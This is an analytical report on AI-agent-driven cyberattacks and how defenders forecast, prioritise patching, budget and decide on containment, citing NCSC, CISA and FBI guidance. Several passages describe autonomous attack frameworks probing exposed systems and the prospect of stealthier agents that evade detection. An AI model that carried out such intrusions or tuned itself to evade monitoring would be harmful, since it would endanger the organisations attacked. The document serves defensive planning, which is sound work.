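Defenders lower the figure, because 50 failed attempts give them 50 chances to notice the attacker. Suppose each failure carries a 20% chance that the company spots the attacker and shuts it out for good. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 19% chance (0.95 × 0.20) of getting the attacker shut out. Even if the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, its overall chance of success never exceeds about 21% (5 ÷ 24). A company that can't prevent every break-in can still greatly reduce its risk by responding to failed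 attempts.

### What nobody has reported yet

On 22 September 2026, Martin wrote in The Record that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the summer's fixes. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September. These statements could both be true, because the rise may have begun in the last week of September or may already have been under way while victims and investigators were still working out what had happened.

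Before an agency can announce a rise in AI-assisted attacks, victims have to notice the break-ins, someone has to work out that an AI agent was involved, and there have to be enough cases to look like more than chance. The FBI issued its notice on ARTEX about three months after the first known misuse.

The longer this delay, the less an absence of reports should reassure an analyst. An analyst might think there is a 50% chance that a rise has begun. If a rise would have only a 30% chance of showing up in reports by now, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). If the chance of it showing up were 90%, the estimate should fall to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). The first case was probably closer to the truth in September, when this type of tool was new and there was no routine way to count its use.

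The analyst had other evidence on 22 September. The Five Eyes agencies had warned in June of changes within months. Every fix issued over the summer revealed a flaw that remained in any system where it hadn't been installed. Booz Allen had written in August that suspected Chinese state attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had said the day before that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. ARTEX was already on GitHub, but CrowdStrike didn't report its use against South Korean banks until two weeks later.

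Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote on 16 September that attackers were using AI for phishing, copying websites and some of the work of an intrusion, but that nobody had seen an increase in the use of zero-days. Sanabria's best guess, which is plausible, was that flaws several years old still worked well enough, so criminals had no reason to put extra effort into zero-days. If so, the figures on zero-days were poor evidence of what attackers could do, because they reflected what attackers needed. Sanabria expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job.

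A careful analyst could have said all this in a short paragraph. No one has reported a rise in attacks to match the summer's fixes, but some attackers already use AI for parts of an intrusion, and the tools are becoming easier to get. Reports lag behind attacks, so a rise may already have begun unseen, and the agencies are likely to report one by the end of the year. If their figures are still flat next spring, this judgement was probably wrong.

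"Likely" is an easy choice now that we know the outcome. At the time it was defensible, but so was "realistic possibility", which another careful analyst might have chosen. The evidence didn't support telling a board that AI had left the threat unchanged, although someone who read only the sentence about attacks could have concluded that.

Reports will also give a skewed picture of the attacks themselves, because investigators find noisy ones most easily. Suppose agents carry out 100 intrusions, 60 of them noisy and 40 quiet, and defenders detect 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They would find 54 noisy intrusions and four quiet ones, and could easily conclude that AI attacks are nearly always noisy. Detected attacks alone can't show how common quiet ones are, so analysts need other signs, such as stolen data that turns up for sale when its owner has no record of a break-in.

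The NCSC finds today's frameworks easy to detect, but cautions that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth". Better stealth could matter more than better hacking skill. In the earlier example, the company had a 20% chance of catching the attacker after each failed attempt, and the attacker succeeded 21% of the time. If a quieter tool cut the company's chance to 2%, the attacker would succeed about 72% of the time, even though each attempt was no more likely to work.

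### What a low estimate costs

Companies can't recover the time they lose by waiting for proof of a threat. Suppose a water company needs 18 months to replace an old control system that attackers will be able to exploit easily in 12 months. If the company starts now, it will be exposed for six months. If it first waits nine months for confirmed attacks on other water companies, it will be exposed for 15.

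The National Academies point out that AI can shorten an attacker's preparation more easily than it can speed up defence, because monitoring, checking alerts and installing fixes require several teams to coordinate and avoid breaking anything. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them, and warn that weaknesses from such periods can last a long time. The NCSC blames years of "tech on the cheap" for the old weaknesses that AI can now find.

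Companies also can't count on AI to make up the lost time. Chismon argues that attackers can automate more freely because they get a clear signal when something works, whereas defenders often can't tell whether an action prevented anything. Reliable automated defence still needs time and research, and Chismon advises organisations to keep improving their security by traditional means in the meantime.

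The volume of repairs is another reason to start early. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tells organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI speeds up the discovery of flaws. A firm can usually handle one urgent update by postponing other work, but handling dozens in a month requires more staff, spare systems for testing and an agreement about when services may go offline. A firm that didn't expect a surge will have arranged none of these.

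Overstating a threat also does harm, mainly by wasting money and making customers stop listening. Whether it does more harm than understating the threat depends on the work in question. When a company will have to do the work anyway, an exaggerated warning only makes it do so too early. Suppose replacing the water company's system two years early costs an extra €40,000, while replacing it too late carries a 20% chance of a €2 million breach, an expected loss of €400,000. The company should act now if it thinks the early threat has more than about a 9% chance of being real (40 ÷ 440).

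The comparison is much less favourable for a product that is useful only against the predicted attack, because if the warning is false, the company has wasted all the money it spent. The comparison also changes when a company rushes. Chismon notes that a bad update or firewall rule can cause the disruption it was supposed to prevent, and that some directors would see little difference between that and disruption caused by an attacker.

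None of this justifies raising a forecast probability to be safe. If an analyst believes the chance is 5% but reports 15% because late preparation is so expensive, the water company will compare the 15% with its 9% threshold and start preparing. The threshold already includes the cost of being late, so raising the forecast counts it twice.

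## How do defenders use these forecasts to plan?

A company that takes a forecast seriously still has to decide what to do first, by when, and whose budget will pay for it. CISA's alert of 30 November 2026 shows one way to turn a forecast into a list of tasks. Nearly everything in the alert follows from three claims about attackers who use agentic offensive frameworks: they rely on the same techniques and weaknesses as before, they work faster, and they attack more organisations and try more routes into each one.

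### From three claims to a list of actions

The first group of actions in CISA's alert limits what an intruder can reach. Organisations should take systems off the internet where they can, install updates promptly, and adopt phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which is sign-in that a fake website can't capture. They should also give every account the fewest permissions it needs and divide the network so that one compromised machine doesn't give access to the rest.

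All of this is old advice, but the claim that attack techniques haven't changed justifies repeating it. If the frameworks broke in by unfamiliar means, nobody could be confident that familiar measures would stop them. The claim that agents will try more routes means the advice also applies to systems that attackers used to ignore. According to Zorz, Florian Roth points out that agents can take the time to search a company's old programming interfaces, forgotten subdomains and even archived copies of its website. A supplier portal that survived for ten years because no skilled intruder bothered with it has therefore lost its main protection.

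The second group of actions concerns detection and relies on the claim about speed. CISA wants defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and to keep their logs on a separate system that an intruder can't alter. Looking for bursts works only while the frameworks remain noisy, and the NCSC warns that they may not. Checking outgoing traffic should stay useful for longer, because an intruder who works slowly still has to get the stolen data out.

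Speed also justifies the third group, which covers the response to an alarm. Organisations should write and rehearse plans for particular kinds of break-in, such as a stolen identity or a leaked password, and practise preserving evidence. They should also name who may carry out containment actions that managers have already approved and staff have already tested. The subheading of *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) lists this "advance authorization" as one of the alert's main demands.

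Any of the three claims could be wrong on its own, and each error would call for a different change to the plan. If agents began to find zero-days routinely, installing updates promptly would protect less, and internal barriers and fast containment would matter more. If attacks slowed down but kept spreading, a small firm would still have to close its old portal, but it might not need anyone on duty at night.

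### Hours for the edge, and an end for old systems

The NCSC gives much the same advice as CISA but sets a stricter order for the work. According to Martin, the agency warned in November that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key or unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years. After the Zero Energy results in December, it gave technical teams three priorities, which KBY Technologies describes in detail.

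Systems connected to the internet are the first priority. For each one that has to stay connected, an organisation should check whether it knows what is exposed, maintains the system fast enough, can detect suspicious activity on it, and can isolate and recover it. Many of these systems could move behind a corporate sign-in, so that strangers see only the sign-in page.

The second priority is old systems. If an organisation can't scan, update or monitor an internet-facing system, the NCSC wants it to plan a replacement or remove the system, and to assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside. Acting on that assumption takes a lot of work, because the organisation has to check the old system for signs of a break-in and limit what it can reach. The third priority covers everything else, including passkeys (a phishing-resistant replacement for passwords), tested backups and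 the removal of unsupported software.

KBY Technologies suggests that a firm start by listing every service reachable from the internet, naming an owner for each, and marking those it can't update within a day. It also expects boards to ask how long the firm takes to install a supplier's fix on these services. Both are sensible, and a small firm can make the list without buying anything.

Official deadlines for installing fixes vary widely. The NCSC now wants internet-facing systems fixed "within hours (rather than days)". Cyber Essentials, the British certificate for basic security, allows 14 days, and American federal agencies have three days for the most dangerous flaws. If attackers start using a flaw five days after its disclosure, a firm that takes the full 14 days is exposed for nine days, while one that meets the three-day deadline isn't exposed. If attackers need only one day, even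 the three-day deadline leaves two days of exposure. The right deadline therefore depends on a forecast of how quickly attackers will move, and a firm that copies its deadline from a standard is relying on the forecast of whoever set that standard.

### The patch wave

In May 2026 the NCSC warned of a "patch wave" of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, which would make shorter deadlines harder to meet. Whitehouse (2026), in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, attributes this to technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. He expects a "forced correction" of that debt in commercial and open-source software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

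When that article appeared, the developers of the strongest models were giving software suppliers early access so the suppliers could fix their products before the public release. That head start lasted only months, since anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. The wave of fixes had also arrived by then, and Martin reported that some single updates contained hundreds. Whitehouse's forecast included no figure, but it gave organisations about six months' notice of work that most then had to do.

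According to The Record, he advised starting with internet-facing systems, automating updates where possible and preparing for more frequent patching. Some older technology may no longer be viable because nobody can secure it.

A steady shortfall in capacity soon becomes serious. Suppose a team can install 40 updates a month but 60 arrive. After half a year, the team is 120 updates behind, which is three months' work. If it installed updates in order of arrival, some of the most dangerous flaws would stay open for weeks. But if ten of each month's 60 updates are urgent, the team can install those first, in about a week, and let the others wait.

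A binding directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June requires American federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them defer action on the rest. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA linked the change to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time available to fix them.

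The directive ranks flaws by four factors, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers already exploit
- whether an attacker could fully automate the exploitation
- whether success would give the attacker full or only partial control of the system

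A flaw that meets all four tests has a three-day deadline. Lower-risk flaws have two weeks or two months.

One of the directive's factors is whether exploiting a flaw can be automated, so more flaws will probably qualify for the three-day deadline as agents improve, even if the rules stay the same. In the example, a rise from ten urgent updates a month to 30 would take up three-quarters of the team's time. An organisation that uses the directive to plan staffing should therefore estimate next year's share of urgent flaws as well as counting this year's.

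### One budget and two forecasts

An organisation can spend money on security without first deciding which forecast is right. In an invented example, a furniture maker with 300 employees has €180,000 for new security work over the next two years. A serious break-in would cost the firm €2 million, and its security manager writes down two forecasts.

In the cautious forecast, criminals mostly run free frameworks on cheap models, and the firm has a 10% chance of a serious break-in over the two years if it changes nothing. In the severe forecast, open-weight models match the Astra models by the spring of 2027, criminals sell attacks as a service, and the firm's chance of a serious break-in is 40%. The expected loss is €200,000 under the first forecast and €800,000 under the second.

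The manager then lists six measures and estimates how much each would cut the loss that remains after the ones above it.

| Measure | Cut in remaining loss | Cost | Saving, cautious forecast | Saving, severe forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take unneeded systems off the internet and automate updates | 40% | €40,000 | €80,000 | €320,000 |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | 25% | €25,000 | €30,000 | €120,000 |
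| Rehearse recovery and approve isolation in advance | 20% | €10,000 | €18,000 | €72,000 |
| Replace the old ordering system two years early | 25% | €40,000 | €18,000 | €72,000 |
| Hire an outside firm to monitor the network at night | 30% | €60,000 | €16,000 | €65,000 |
| Buy a product that detects AI-written malware | 5% | €30,000 | €2,000 | €8,000 |

The first three measures save more than they cost under both forecasts, so the firm can start on them immediately for €75,000. Each pays for itself if the chance of a break-in is above about 8%. Replacing the ordering system and hiring night monitoring are worthwhile only under the severe forecast, and the malware product isn't worth buying under either.

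The order of the list matters because each measure can prevent only the break-ins that the measures above it don't. Night monitoring would appear to save €240,000 under the severe forecast if judged by itself, which is the kind of figure suppliers usually put in sales presentations. Once the four measures above it are in place, it saves €65,000, barely more than its cost.

The manager can also work out how likely a break-in must be to justify each remaining measure. The threshold is about 22% for replacing the ordering system and 37% for the monitoring. If the manager gives the severe forecast a 30% chance of being right and the cautious one 70%, the overall chance of a break-in is 19% (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%), so both measures can wait. If confidence in the severe forecast rises to 50%, the overall chance becomes 25%, and the firm should replace the ordering system.

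To keep this from turning into an argument at every board meeting, the manager agrees in advance which observations would change the plan.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy | The severe forecast is on schedule | Replace the ordering system |
| Investigators find a service that runs frameworks for paying criminals | Many more people can attack the firm | Raise the estimate and review both measures |
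| Similar firms lose data in break-ins that start and finish overnight | Office-hours cover is too thin | Hire the night monitoring |
| None of these by the end of 2027, and official counts stay flat | The cautious forecast was closer | Release the money for other work |

All of these observations come from outside the firm, which should also watch its own records. If urgent fixes start taking two weeks instead of three days, the chance of a break-in has risen, whatever attackers are doing.

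If a firm waits for a signal before starting slow work, it stays exposed until the work is finished. For example, if the new ordering system takes a year to install and the signal comes in May 2027, the firm will be exposed until May 2028. The five worthwhile measures cost €175,000 of the €180,000 budget, so the firm could shorten the delay by spending the remaining €5,000 now on a design and a supplier's quote. Work could then start the week the signal arrives.

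The least certain numbers in the example are the percentages by which each measure cuts the loss, because nobody has good data on them for attacks by agents, so the manager should try several values. If the first measure cut the loss by only 25%, it would still save €50,000 under the cautious forecast, more than its €40,000 cost. The case for night monitoring depends much more on the percentage chosen, which is another reason to postpone it.

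### If the advice is always the basics

A sceptical director could conclude that forecasting is a waste of time, because every agency recommends updates, strong sign-in, backups and practice, whichever forecast it believes. KBY Technologies notes that the NCSC itself acknowledges its advice isn't new. Such a director would have the company stop paying for forecasts and spend the money on installing updates.

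The director's objection is nearly right for a firm that has done none of these things. Both forecasts pointed to the same three measures for the furniture maker to take first, and a long study of the future would only have delayed them. The objection is weaker for a firm that has started and can't do everything at once.

Forecasts change which systems defenders secure first. A firm that expected skilled intruders to look for its most valuable systems might reasonably have updated those first. If agents examine everything they can reach, a neglected booking page may need attention before a well-protected payroll system. Zorz reports that Roth goes further and recommends "defensive minimalism", which means reducing what attackers can reach to the smallest set of functions that people need for their jobs. Firms would then remove any service that nobody can justify keeping, instead of leaving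 it running until somebody finds a reason to remove it, as many do now.

Staffing depends on the forecast too. A three-day deadline means someone has to work at the weekend when a serious flaw becomes public on a Friday evening. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and illness. Most companies with 300 employees couldn't hire that many, and would have to pay an outside firm or share a service with others. The FBI's doubts about periodic penetration tests imply more frequent testing, which also costs money.

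The most important change may be to give on-call engineers standing permission to switch systems off. Suppose an agent needs 40 minutes to get from its first foothold to a customer database, and an alarm goes off after five. If the engineer needs a director's approval and getting it takes an hour, the data will have been gone for 25 minutes by the time the approval comes. If the engineer already has permission and acts within ten minutes of the alarm, the attack ends with at least 25 minutes to spare. An hour's delay would hardly have mattered against an intruder who took three days, so the forecast of faster attacks is the reason to change the rule.

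Standing permission also has risks, since an engineer who disconnects a hospital's patient records because of a false alarm may do more harm than an intruder would have. That is presumably why CISA asks organisations to test containment actions as well as approve them. The furniture maker might let its engineer disconnect the online shop at any hour but require a second opinion before stopping the factory machines.

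### Should defenders use agents too?

If a person takes an hour to make a decision, a company could let software make it instead, but Chismon warns that defenders can't yet automate as freely as attackers. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake that all offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems". Whether an exploit works is a technical question, but a defender deciding whether to cut off the sales department for an afternoon has to consider what the company can tolerate. According to Martin, Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each such action and answer for it.

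Chismon recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts, where a mistake would only waste some of an analyst's time. He suggests judging riskier uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A company might soon automate locking one employee's account at midnight, because that is easy to reverse. A new firewall rule across a whole factory is riskier because it could affect hundreds of machines unpredictably. The same five criteria would help a company decide which actions its engineers may take without asking.

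Zhuo and colleagues take the opposing view that defending against cyber attacks requires teaching AI agents to hack. Booz Allen, which sells such work, also wants these agents developed faster. An agent that attacks a company's own systems can find weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. The task also suits AI, which Chismon thinks works best when it gets a clear signal of success. A break-in gives that signal, which defensive work usually lacks.

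This approach has two problems. First, a good testing tool may spread beyond testers, as ARTEX did, so developers would have to control who can obtain their strongest agents. Second, defenders may already have a backlog of repairs. An agent that finds 30 more flaws a month doesn't help a team that is already falling 20 updates further behind each month, unless it also shows which flaws matter most or helps write and test the fixes.

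Others are more hopeful that agents will relieve such bottlenecks. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* quotes a speaker who said that people in government were finding vulnerabilities that "would have taken weeks or months to find". AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC that suggests using AI to harden systems and improve threat detection. Skilled testers are scarce and expensive, so many smaller firms have never had their networks thoroughly examined. Even an imperfect agent could be a large improvement for them.

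User-friendly hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s, according to a guest commentary from RUSI, the British defence think tank. Attackers used them, but serious defenders also adopted them for their own tests, and they became standard tools. The commentary describes the period before defenders adapt as the most dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because those tools still required a fairly skilled operator. Today's frameworks require less skill, so attackers may adopt them faster.

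The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Computer Weekly reports that the agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, envisages "red" agents that identify weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, sometimes without human intervention. His colleague Chismon accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy, and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on the problem. The two positions are compatible if Haigh is describing a goal rather than what can be deployed now.

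Chismon's position is the safer basis for budgeting over the next two years. A company can use agents now to search for its own weaknesses and sort alerts, since a mistake in either job does little harm. It shouldn't cancel a replacement or leave a night shift unfilled because it expects autonomous defence to arrive in time.

### Who is least able to keep up?

The new deadlines are hardest on organisations with few staff. In May 2026, Greater Birmingham Chambers (2026) warned local businesses that the 14-day limit in Cyber Essentials was already hard to meet, and that the patching processes of firms seeking the certificate couldn't handle the volume of updates. If these firms can't patch within 14 days, they can't meet a target of hours without automatic updates or outside help. Many of them were also protected by being too small to justify a tailored attack, and Koch expects agents to remove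 that protection.

Public bodies and operators of essential services may have money and specialists but still depend on equipment that its maker no longer supports, or that they can't stop for repairs. Check Point's *The NCSC Patch Wave Is Coming* addresses its warning to these organisations in particular. Check Point sells them a product for this problem, so its choice of audience is partly commercial, but a hospital that runs an old scanner around the clock does have fewer options than an online shop.

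Some of the pressure will pass from governments to their suppliers. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, CISA's directive doesn't apply directly to contractors, but agencies must review their contracts to make sure that contractors who run government systems can comply. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, has given those services until 7 December 2026 to adopt matching rules. Other customers may also benefit if providers fix the same product for everyone.

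*The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, suggests that leaders without a technical background ask their security team whether the organisation has a programme for managing vulnerabilities, and whether that programme needs to change if AI finds many more of them. In a firm of 20 people, there may be nobody doing this work. It is then usually best to move email, files and customer records to a provider that installs updates itself. The firm would still have to protect its own accounts and ask what access the provider has, because the intruders in the ConnectWise case reached their victims through a service they had bought to keep their backups safe.
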